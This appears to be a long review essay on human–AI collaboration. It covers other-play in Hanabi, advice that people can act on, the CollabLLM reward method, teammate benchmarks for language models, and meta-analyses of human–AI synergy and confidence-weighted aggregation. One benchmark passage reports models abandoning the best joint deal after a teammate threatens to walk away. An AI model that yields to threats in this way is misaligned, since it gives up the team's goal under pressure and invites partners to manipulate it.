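Other-play relabels the partner's game at random each time. In Hanabi it swaps the colours, which makes no difference to the rules:

max E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], averaged over every permitted relabelling φ

A secret meaning for "blue" no longer helps, because the partner's blue may be the agent's red. Suppose one of the ten levers is worth only 0.9 points and the rest are still worth 1. Two agents trained separately through self-play will each choose one of the nine better levers and match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. An agent trained through other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that a stranger can also single out.

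Hu and colleagues then compared how Hanabi agents played with their training partner and with partners from separate training runs. The "extra task" in the table was to predict whether each of the agent's own cards was playable, which encouraged the agent to rely on facts about the cards.

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
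| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the first column differ by less than 0.2, while those in the second range from 2.5 to 22. A developer who looked only at the first column could not tell which agent to choose as a partner. Other researchers had reported the same failure a year earlier in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), where mixed pairs of learned agents scored only slightly above zero.

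Twenty people from a board game club then played one game with the best other-play bot, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a leading self-play bot, averaging 9.15. The self-play bot had scored about 21 with separately trained versions of itself, so scoring well with other bots did not guarantee scoring well with people.

Several strategies can be equally good by other-play's standard and still be incompatible with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a rule for choosing among them. Other-play also trains agents to ignore labels, which people often use to coordinate. If one of ten equal levers were painted red, most people would probably pull it and expect a stranger to do the same, but an agent trained to ignore labels could not use the color to choose a lever.

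A good joint score does not guarantee that people will like the agent either. In 2021 Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with an other-play bot and with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) likewise reports that people considered rule-based agents better teammates, even though learned agents had begun to perform slightly better. Strouse and colleagues found that people playing Overcooked preferred the agent trained with a human model to the one from population play, although they delivered about as much soup with each.

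People do not seem to dislike agents just because they are learned. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a Hanabi experiment in which 241 participants rated some learned agents above the rule-based ones. SmartBot's advantage in the earlier study may have come from its use of common human conventions, which a partner can follow without guessing. Preference matters because people can stop using a partner they dislike, whatever the pair's joint score.

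### Advice that people can use

Many AI systems only advise a person, such as a doctor or a loan officer, who then decides. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) study the simplest version of this arrangement, in which the person either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. They argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy.

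Suppose a person who gets 80% of cases right has 100 to decide. Of these, 70 are routine and 30 are unusual, and the person can tell which are which.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 70 routine cases | 63 | 69 |
| Right on the 30 unusual cases | 27 | 16 |
| Right in total, working alone | 90 | 85 |
| The person's best policy | accept everything | accept routine advice, solve the unusual cases |
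| Right in total, with the person | 90 | 69 + 24 = 93 |

Model A is more accurate, but its mistakes are spread evenly, so the person cannot tell when to step in. Model B makes most of its mistakes where the person expects them.

The best policy also depends on what mistakes and effort cost. Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one cost β. The person is right with probability a and spends effort worth λ on each case they solve. If the advice is right with probability p, accepting it is worth p − β(1 − p) on average, and solving the case is worth a − β(1 − a) − λ. The person should therefore accept when

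p > a − λ/(1 + β)

With a = 0.8, β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75, so the person should accept all of model A's advice and only model B's routine advice, as in the table. After subtracting the penalties for mistakes and effort, the team with model B is worth 83 and the team with model A 80. The two teams are worth the same if the effort of solving a case rises to 0.2, so model B is the better adviser only below that level. As the penalty for mistakes grows, effort matters less, and the threshold approaches the person's own accuracy.

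Standard training accounts for none of this. It penalises errors on unusual cases even if the person will ignore the advice there. Bansal and colleagues trained models directly for the expected value of the team's decisions. On real data from high-stakes decisions, the most accurate model did not always make the best team, and training for the team improved its expected value. They calculated that value using assumptions about the person's skill and the seriousness of mistakes. It would be lower if the person accepted bad advice or rejected good advice.

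Chess gives a similar result for agents that act. Suppose a grandmaster and a beginner take turns choosing moves for the same side. A sacrifice that needs five exact follow-up moves is now a blunder, because the beginner will choose some of them. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade and colleagues (2024) used collaborative forms of chess and found that conventional engines made poor partners for weaker ones. They then built agents that took the weaker partner into account. These agents did better in the collaborative games than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, even though they were worse at ordinary chess. The partners were chess programs, so the experiment does not show how people would fare.

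### Rewarding where a conversation leads

The people whose ratings train a language model usually judge one answer at a time. Suppose a user asks for help with an article about a trip. A model that immediately writes a polished article may get a high rating, but if the user wanted something for schoolchildren, they will spend the next ten minutes correcting it. Asking first who will read the article seems less impressive at that moment, but may save the user those ten minutes.

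*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a way to reward the second reply. For each possible reply, the method simulates several ways in which the conversation might continue, with another language model playing the user. It then scores the whole conversation against the user's goal and averages the results:

value of a reply = the average of R(conversation so far + simulated continuation, given goal g)

R is a score for a complete conversation. Further training makes the model more likely to give replies with high values, so it favors a question if the conversations that follow go better. *CollabLLM* reports that, in a study with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent was 10.4% lower than with the comparison models.

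The simulated user serves the same purpose as the imitated cook in Overcooked and has a similar weakness. If the simulated user answers every question patiently and in full, the model may learn to ask more questions than a tired person will put up with. The study with real people is therefore better evidence than any simulation score. It suggests that changing the reward can make a model a better partner without making it more capable in general.

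### Language models as teammates

The models in these experiments are now old. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 18 current models and 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, clinical cases, negotiations and programming problems. A model does each task first alone with all the information, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and finally in a team where a scripted teammate causes trouble. Only tasks that the model solved alone count towards its score, so a failure in the last version should come from teamwork rather than a lack of ability.

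The highest score was 82.2 out of 100, by Google's Gemini 4 Argon when set to reason at length. At their default settings, the five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged as follows:

| What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report a teammate's misconduct | 100 |
| Refuse an unsafe shortcut | 96 |
| Find out what teammates know | 88 |
| Keep the team on its main goal | 83 |
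| Check and repair work it takes over | 81 |
| Help without being asked | 73 |
| Bring an upset teammate back into the work | 45 |
| Hold out for the best joint deal | 16 |

The models scored lowest on negotiation. In one task, two groups of campers divide food, water and firewood, and the goal is to find the split with the highest combined value. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 after the other group's leader threatened to walk away. The leading models found the best split every time when working alone. They reached it in 84% of runs with a cooperative teammate, but in only 14% with a pushy one.

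The loss was small, since the deals reached 95% of the best joint total on average. Only one of the 13 human pairs whose negotiations the researchers adapted reached the best deal, although those people were bargaining for themselves. The low score exaggerates how much a team would lose in one negotiation, but if a model gives in to threats, its partners could learn to make them.

When an agent failed to help a colleague, it was usually because it hadn't noticed that help was needed. In a purchasing task, a supplier announced that prices would rise on Monday, the day an £18,640 order from a colleague on leave was due to go out. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders from the increase. The reverse happened in a hospital scheduling task, where Opus caught a colleague's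 dangerous mistake and Astra missed it because it never opened the list.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, asked whether a capable model uses a human partner at the right times. A model and a person each control a figure in a maze, and the team succeeds when either reaches the exit. Only one figure can move per turn, and the model decides which. The table shows how often it gave the person the first move.

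| Model | Mazes solved alone | First move to the person, routes equal | First move to the person, person closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models involved the person mainly when it helped. Command R, a much weaker model from 2024, involved the person often, but apparently regardless of who was closer. Counting how often each model involved the person would not have shown this difference.

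The experiment was small, with four models and four human players, who had all co-written the paper. It was also an easy case for the models, because they could see the whole maze and work out exactly when the person had the advantage. At work, a colleague's advantage often comes from information the model doesn't have, such as what a client said on the phone.

Predicting how a person will respond is harder. *Kolab* (2026) gave models recordings of people working with AI agents and asked them to predict whether a person would accept the AI's work and how they would rate it. GPT-6 ranked people's satisfaction most accurately, with a correlation of 0.379, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Most people had given high ratings, and guessing the most common rating every time produced smaller errors than any of the models. Showing the models the whole workflow did not consistently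 help them predict acceptance. This is a problem for the reasoning of Bansal and colleagues, which requires a model to work out for itself when its user will accept advice.

### Will stronger general models close the gap?

Language models have one large advantage over the cooks and card players because they learn from human writing, which contains much of the information that self-play leaves out. A model trained on text about traffic has learned that British drivers keep left, and a model asked to choose among ten levers would probably pull the red one. Sutton could fairly say that this came from general methods and more data, without anyone having to write a theory of conventions.

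The recent tests partly support him. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the leading models scored 31 points higher on average than the seven open-weight models (which anyone can download), even though each model was judged only on tasks it could do alone. The gap was widest where a model had to notice or find out something. The leading models scored 73% against 16% for helping unasked, and 88% against 30% for gathering what teammates knew. The capable models also made better use of the person in the maze.

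But capability left much unexplained. Models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. Longer reasoning added at most 5.7 points to the score, and one of the six models tested this way got worse. Models that did better on other skills tended to do worse at holding firm in a negotiation, the only skill with this pattern, and longer reasoning made them give way more often. Among the leading models, 62% of all failures came after the model had recognised the problem, so better recognition would not have prevented them. *CentaurBench* had already found that the model that does a job best is often not the best at helping another model do it.

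*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that better collaboration needs dedicated effort. The pattern of scores fits this view. The leading models did best at refusing unsafe shortcuts and reporting misconduct, which Wu and colleagues expected because AI companies put so much training into safety. However, those tasks may be easier. Companies also train their models to be helpful in conversation, so the scores cannot show how well models would collaborate without such training. A fairer test would compare several generations of models with and without *CollabLLM*-style training, to see whether the benefit of that training shrinks.

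Such a test would also need human partners. Wu and colleagues used only scripts and other language models as teammates, and they say they have not yet shown that their score predicts how much a model adds to other teams. People adapt to a partner's habits, as they did in the kitchens, and some adapt better than others. These adaptations could hide a model's faults or expose new ones.

On present evidence, stronger models will probably keep getting better at working out what a partner knows and needs. They are less likely to learn to act well on that knowledge if their training rewards something else. A model that gives in to a threat has often understood its teammate well, so a developer who wants it to hold out for the better deal will have to reward it for doing so.

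## Do people and AI together outperform the better of the two?

Even a good partner may not be worth having if one member of the team would do better alone. Suppose a person is right in 80% of cases and an AI system in 90%, and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to err on a case the person gets wrong than on any other. In 100 cases we would expect this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
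|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

The person, the AI or both are right in 98 cases, so someone who always knew which to believe would score 98. Always following the AI gives 90. A person who overrides the AI at random in 30% of cases gets 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87, which is the joint score in the earlier example. Doing better than the AI alone therefore depends on knowing which of the two to trust in each case.

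The person can improve on the AI only in the eight cases where they are right and it is wrong, and can do harm only in the 18 where the reverse is true. If the person insists on their own answer in a share h of the eight and a share s of the 18, then

synergy = 8h − 18s

The random overrider has h = s = 0.3 and loses 3 points. Someone who insists in 60% of the eight and 20% of the 18 gains 4.8 and loses 3.6, so the team scores 91.2. To add anything, the person must be more than 18/8, or 2.25, times as likely to insist when they are right as when they are wrong. This break-even ratio is the AI's odds of being right (9 to 1) divided by the person's (4 to 1), and it rises steeply as the AI improves:

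| AI alone (person alone: 80) | At least one right | Most the person could add | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 96 | 16 | 1 |
| 90 | 98 | 8 | 2.25 |
| 98 | 99.6 | 1.6 | 12.25 |

This assumes that the person's and the AI's errors are independent. If the AI in the first example erred only on cases that the person also got wrong, at least one of them would be right in only 90 cases, and even perfect judgment about which answer to trust could not produce synergy. If they never erred on the same case, at least one would always be right.

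Uplift is much easier to achieve. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many experiments give people advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are, so people could improve just by always following it.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only those that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 results because many experiments had several conditions or measures of success.

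Some of the experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary:

g = J × (average of the combination − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect size. Suppose the combination averages 87, the AI averages 90 and the standard deviation is 10. The uncorrected effect size is −0.3. With 20 scores in each group, J is about 0.98, so g is −0.29. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

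Compared with people alone, the combinations did better by 0.64 on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse by 0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points. The loss varied greatly with the task and with who was stronger:

| Experiments | Average synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
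|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a review is genuine or fake. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so the average gain on those tasks could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of task (p = 0.006).

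Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks divide more naturally between a person and an AI than decision tasks do. A person who wants a picture can supply the idea and let the AI fill in the routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the job in advance. Average synergy in those experiments was +0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to +0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

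The overall average is a poor guide to how any particular workplace will do. About 98% of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error, and the differences in the table explain only some of it. The experiments also leave out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where working together might be most valuable.

Comparing a team with the better of the two could also make synergy look slightly worse than it is when the person and the AI are close in ability. Even if they are equally good, one will usually score a little higher by luck, and the team is then compared with that lucky score. Publication bias, the tendency for journals to print favourable results, should make synergy look better than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias in the figures for synergy, but they did find signs in those for uplift, so the gain of 0.64 may be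 too high.

### Who is stronger, and who decides

In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its view and a person made the final decision, so the result depended on how well the person could judge the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which included the fake hotel reviews and a task of classifying bird pictures. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks.

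| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| At least one right, if errors were independent | 88% | 95% |

With the hotel reviews, people did no better than if they had replaced the AI's answer with their own in a random 22% of cases. They were barely better than the 50% expected from guessing at telling fake reviews from genuine ones, so they had little basis for spotting the AI's mistakes. With the birds, choosing at random between answers that were 81% and 73% accurate could not have produced 90% accuracy. People must have had some idea of when the AI was wrong, and they achieved about two-thirds of the gain that would have been possible if their errors and the AI's were independent.

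Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. If they are right, giving a person the final say, a common safeguard, works worst where the AI is strongest. A hospital that lets a doctor overrule a more accurate program may lower the accuracy of its decisions, though it may still want the doctor there to catch rare but disastrous errors, which barely affect average accuracy.

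### The same pattern with generative AI

These experiments are old for this field. Most involved programs that classify or predict, and few involved generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The newer pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the first. Uplift was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The loss looks larger than the 0.23 in the first analysis, but the intervals overlap, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. There is no good evidence that synergy has become easier or harder to achieve.

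AI agents did most of the work in this analysis. OpenAI's models searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. A Claude model then rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers made similar checks themselves but describe them as a sanity check. A sample of 30 could easily miss an occasional error.

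The estimate of synergy comes from only 54 experiments. All of them had to pass peer review, which takes time, so we can probably learn little from them about the models of autumn 2026. A stronger model might make synergy harder to achieve, as in the second table above, or its explanations might be good enough for people to catch more of its mistakes.

In the new analysis, synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031), which gives some support to dividing the work. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for multiple tests, so one or two such results would be expected by chance. Experiments in which the AI explained its answers also showed more uplift (p = 0.002), whereas explanations had made no significant difference in the older studies.

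### Did people have a chance to learn?

Participants in these experiments rarely had the chance to learn which of the AI's answers to check. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and recorded what people could have learned during each experiment. In the typical study, participants came for a single session, had no practice and worked through 30 cases without finding out whether any of their answers were right.

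Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback, meaning that people learned the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues compared synergy with and without it:

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) | +0.34 (−0.01 to +0.69) |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) | +0.60 (0.00 to +0.94) |

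The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. The model estimates each difference directly, so the estimate may not equal the gap between the two averages. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback had no detectable effect.

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. If an AI says that a review is fake because it mentions no details of the room, a person can't tell whether that is a good clue. After learning which of twenty reviews were fake, they might notice that the clue often fails.

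The evidence for it is tentative. Both intervals for synergy with feedback include zero, so the studies do not establish that feedback produces synergy. Only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which measure how far the data shift the odds towards one hypothesis over another. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect of feedback was 2.36 across all studies, which is weak evidence, and 21 among those with explanations, which is strong evidence by the usual standards.

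Even a strong association would not show that feedback was the cause. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the researchers who chose to provide it may also have chosen easier tasks or better explanations. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding each of 12 other study features to their model in turn. The direction of the effects stayed the same, but this cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded.

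*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* concluded in its May 2026 preprint that explanations increase synergy "only" when people can use feedback to check the AI. The version published in September is more cautious, saying "mainly" instead and adding that the results are correlational.

Berger and colleagues argue that their figures may still understate the benefit of learning. Most studies report one average over all the cases, which mixes people's first attempts with their last ones. In three studies with results for each case, people learned to side with a better AI when they had useful information to learn from.

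But people need to learn more than to side with the better party. In the first example, someone who learned to follow the AI every time would raise synergy from −3 to zero. To raise it above zero, they would have to learn where the AI goes wrong. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes only about three mistakes in 30 cases, which is very little to learn from, even with perfect feedback. A much better test would give each person several hundred cases and show the correct answers to a random half of the participants.

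Many jobs also give poor feedback. A loan officer who turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, and a doctor may wait months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning. An employer could have staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, but that helps only if the new cases resemble the old ones.

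### Combining answers by formula

A person and an AI can each answer without seeing the other's answer, and a statistical rule can then combine the two, so the person doesn't have to decide which to trust. Berger and colleagues describe synergy as well documented for this method, in contrast to the mixed results when people interact with an AI.

The rule works best when it takes account of how sure the person and the AI each are. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that an X-ray shows no fracture, and an AI is 70% sure that it shows one. The doctor's odds are 19 to 1 against a fracture, and the AI's are 7 to 3 in favour. If their evidence is independent and half of such X-rays show a fracture, dividing the doctor's odds by the AI's gives combined odds of about 8 to 1 against. The doctor's answer is therefore more likely to be right, even if the AI is more accurate on average. On another X-ray, the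 AI may be more sure than the doctor, and then its answer is more likely to be right.

This method, called confidence weighting, depends on calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the person or system is right. If the doctor is right only 60% of the time when claiming to be 95% sure, the doctor's true odds are 3 to 2. The evidence then slightly favours a fracture, and the formula has given the wrong answer. Past cases can show how often a given doctor is right when claiming to be 95% sure.

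Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this with 1,200 photographs of things such as bears, ovens and bicycles. They distorted each photograph to four degrees, and 145 people sorted the images into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs did the same task. Nearly all the programs got some images wrong that all six people who saw them got right with confidence, and for other images the reverse was true.

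In their model, each judge gets a noisy signal about every category, and the signal is stronger on average for the correct one. Let a and b be the strengths of two judges' signals, measured against the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between their noise. When both have equally noisy signals, the best combination of the two has strength

r = √[(a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)]

and a higher r means higher accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a program, but about 0.7 between two people or two programs. The next table applies these figures to a person whose signal has strength 2 and programs of increasing strength.

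| Strength of the program alone | Person and program | Two different programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.39 | 2.17 |
| 2.5 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.42 |

When the person and the program are equally good, adding the person helps more than adding a second program, because the second program would repeat more of the first one's mistakes. At strength 3, the person still improves on the program alone, so there is synergy, but a second program would help more. At strength 5, adding the person brings no improvement.

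Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" for the case where a person and a program together outperform both a pair of people and a pair of programs. In their data, this occurred only when the person and the program performed at fairly similar levels. The comparison with a pair of programs matters to an employer because a second program usually costs far less than a person's time. Even if an experiment finds that a person and an AI together outperform either alone, a second AI might have helped more than the person did.

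On the most distorted images, the mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the model used the person's and the program's confidence and corrected for the categories that each tended to confuse, compared with 63.6% when it did neither. The program's confidence mattered more than the person's, partly because it scored all 16 categories, while the person gave only one rating.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simpler method that works for teams of any size. For a question with two possible answers, each member's confidence counts as positive if they choose the first and negative if they choose the second. The method multiplies each figure by a weight learned from past cases and adds up the results. The team chooses the first answer if the total is positive and the second if it is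 negative. The method takes seconds to run on a desktop computer, while the earlier model can take a long time.

One study tested a method that combines human and AI answers using the confidence behind each, on a task where the AI was slightly better than the experts. Neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 had to tell a published research abstract from a copy with altered results. Each model picked the version whose text was more predictable to it, and its confidence was the difference in predictability between the two. Adding a human improved every team of models, and a human with one model did better than two models. When the method ignored confidence and counted only the answers, teams with a human were no longer reliably better than teams without one.

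On the distorted photographs, however, Yáñez and colleagues found that ignoring confidence made no difference to teams of people and programs, whereas Steyvers and colleagues had found that it did on the same photographs. Yáñez and colleagues attribute their result to the programs giving high scores to nearly all their answers, which made the scores less informative. The earlier model may have made better use of the scores because it used all 16 of them. Whether confidence helps therefore depends on the formula as well as on the people and programs.

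Yáñez and colleagues chose their task and models partly because the performance gap between humans and AI was small. They say that a vastly superior AI may make a human partner useless, and that this may become more common as models improve. Their results show that a human somewhat weaker than the AI can help, but give no reason to expect the same of a much weaker one.

### Doctors and language models

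Answers are harder to combine when there is no fixed list to choose from. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written medical cases and the 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had given for them on an online platform. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses for each case. Software used a standard medical vocabulary to match different names for the same illness.

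Each diagnosis then earned 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Suppose a doctor correctly lists a blood clot in the lung first, and two models list it second, each after a different wrong diagnosis. If all three have equal weight, the clot gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 points and each wrong diagnosis gets 1. Wrong answers tend to scatter across many illnesses, so the right diagnosis usually accumulates more points than any one of them.

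Zöller and colleagues weighted the members unequally. They used a fifth of the cases to learn how much each model's list should count, and tested the result on the rest. A member gained weight by being right, especially when others were wrong. In a group of five, a member gained 0.8 for being the only one to get a case right, and nothing for a case everyone got right. Few doctors had diagnosed enough cases to earn a weight of their own, so all doctors shared one.

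Four of the five models did better than the average doctor, and the five together outperformed 85% of doctors. Yet adding one doctor improved the results of every model, and groups of doctors and models did better than groups of either alone, because doctors and models made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a doctor had included it 30 to 38% of the time, depending on the model.

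That is well below the 51% of all cases in which a doctor listed the correct diagnosis, so the errors were not independent. Doctors are more likely than average to miss a diagnosis that a model also misses. The 98% at the start of this section is therefore too optimistic for tasks like this one, though some room for synergy remains.

The models are now several generations old. Zöller and colleagues also warn that their cases were not typical of medical practice, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases and left out many common, simple ones. They regard the improvement as an upper bound on what a clinic could expect. They haven't tested whether doctors who saw the combined list would make better final diagnoses, and doctors who could overrule the list would again have to decide whom to trust.

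Combining answers by formula has other drawbacks. It saves no time, because the person must finish the whole case before the AI can contribute. It also requires past cases with known answers. Zöller and colleagues suggest saving effort by consulting a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the models or has little confidence.

The numbers from the start of the section show how this might work for a question with two possible answers. The person and the AI agree in 74 cases out of 100 and are right in 72 of them. A second person, also right 80% of the time, settles the other 26 and gets 20.8 right, for a total of 92.8. But the second person may share more of the first one's mistakes. If they are still right 80% of the time overall, but in only 60% of the cases the first person gets wrong and 85% of the others, the total is 89.6, slightly worse than the AI alone.

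### Who leads a team of researchers and AI

Real teams usually talk, divide up the work and decide who is in charge rather than combine their answers by formula. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams at assessing whether published results in quantitative social science are reproducible. This typically involves rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether the results match. The AI-assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams but did not outperform the human-only teams.

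This is less encouraging than the average uplift in the pooled experiments, and it suggests that teams sharing a demanding job may not get even uplift from AI. One possible reason is that reproducibility checks need the kind of judgment that the research agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues lacked, although they were good at the engineering. If AI is similarly uneven at checking other people's research, it makes sense to let it run the code while a person decides which discrepancies matter. But speeding up the easy part may add little if the team's results depend mostly on how well its members handle the hard part together.

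## Is a group's ability separate from the ability of its members?

How well a team handles a hard job together might depend only on what each member brings to it. Suppose we could write a team's score as

Y = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) + e

where each a is what one member would add to any team, and e is an extra amount, positive or negative, that comes from this particular combination of members. If e is always close to zero, improving individuals is enough. A company that wants better teams can train its staff, hire more able people or buy a more capable AI system. If e varies a lot, equally able teams will get very different results, and someone has to work on the team as well as on its members.

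### An intelligence test for groups

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single score for each person, called the first factor, which accounts for as much of the variation across all the tests as possible. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation, and psychologists call it general intelligence.

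Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups. They tested 699 people across two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The groups brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Each group then played draughts against a computer.

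Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. That figure largely determines how much the first factor can account for. If k tasks all correlate equally with one another at r, then

share of the variation = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five tasks and r = 0.28, the first factor would account for 42% of the variation, and Woolley and colleagues found 43%. The second factor accounted for only 18%. The first factor's share is well above the 20% that five completely unrelated tasks would give, though that baseline makes it less impressive than it may sound. More than half the variation was specific to particular tasks.

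The factor also predicted how well groups played draughts, which was not part of the test (r = 0.52), while the average intelligence of their members had no statistically significant relationship with the result (r = 0.18). The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, found a similar factor and ended with a harder task, in which groups designed and built a model house under strict building rules. When 63 people did this task alone, the more intelligent ones did better (r = 0.33). In groups, average intelligence again did not significantly predict performance, but the collective intelligence factor did.

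Woolley and colleagues then looked for features that high-scoring groups had in common:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with the collective intelligence factor |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

The researchers measured social sensitivity with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of their eyes. Groups with more women did better, mainly because women scored higher on this test. Members of some groups wore badges that recorded who was speaking, and the groups in which a few people dominated the conversation did worse. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict a group's score.

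None of these correlations is large. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which is about 17% for speaking turns, 7% for social sensitivity and 2% for average intelligence. The correlations are also very uncertain. In the first study, the correlation between average intelligence and the factor was 0.19, which was not statistically significant, but with only 40 groups the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.47.

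Assigning people to groups at random may also understate how much members' intelligence matters to an employer. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average scores of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only 8.7, because high and low scores tend to cancel out. A company that recruits only high scorers can create much larger differences between teams than the experiment did.

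### Whose ability is social sensitivity?

Even if all these correlations hold, they do not show that e is large. Social sensitivity is an individual skill, like arithmetic. Someone who notices that a quiet colleague disagrees will probably notice it in any team, so it is part of that person's a. The result suggests that intelligence tests miss some of what people contribute to groups, which is a weaker claim than that groups have an ability of their own.

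Other features, such as diversity and how evenly members share the conversation, belong to the group rather than to any one member. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* describes research on cognitive style, such as whether people think mainly in words, in pictures of objects or in spatial diagrams. Groups with a moderate mixture of styles scored highest. Those with too little variety lacked some useful way of approaching problems, and those with too much struggled to agree on a strategy. The same person could therefore improve one group and make another worse, depending on the other members' styles.

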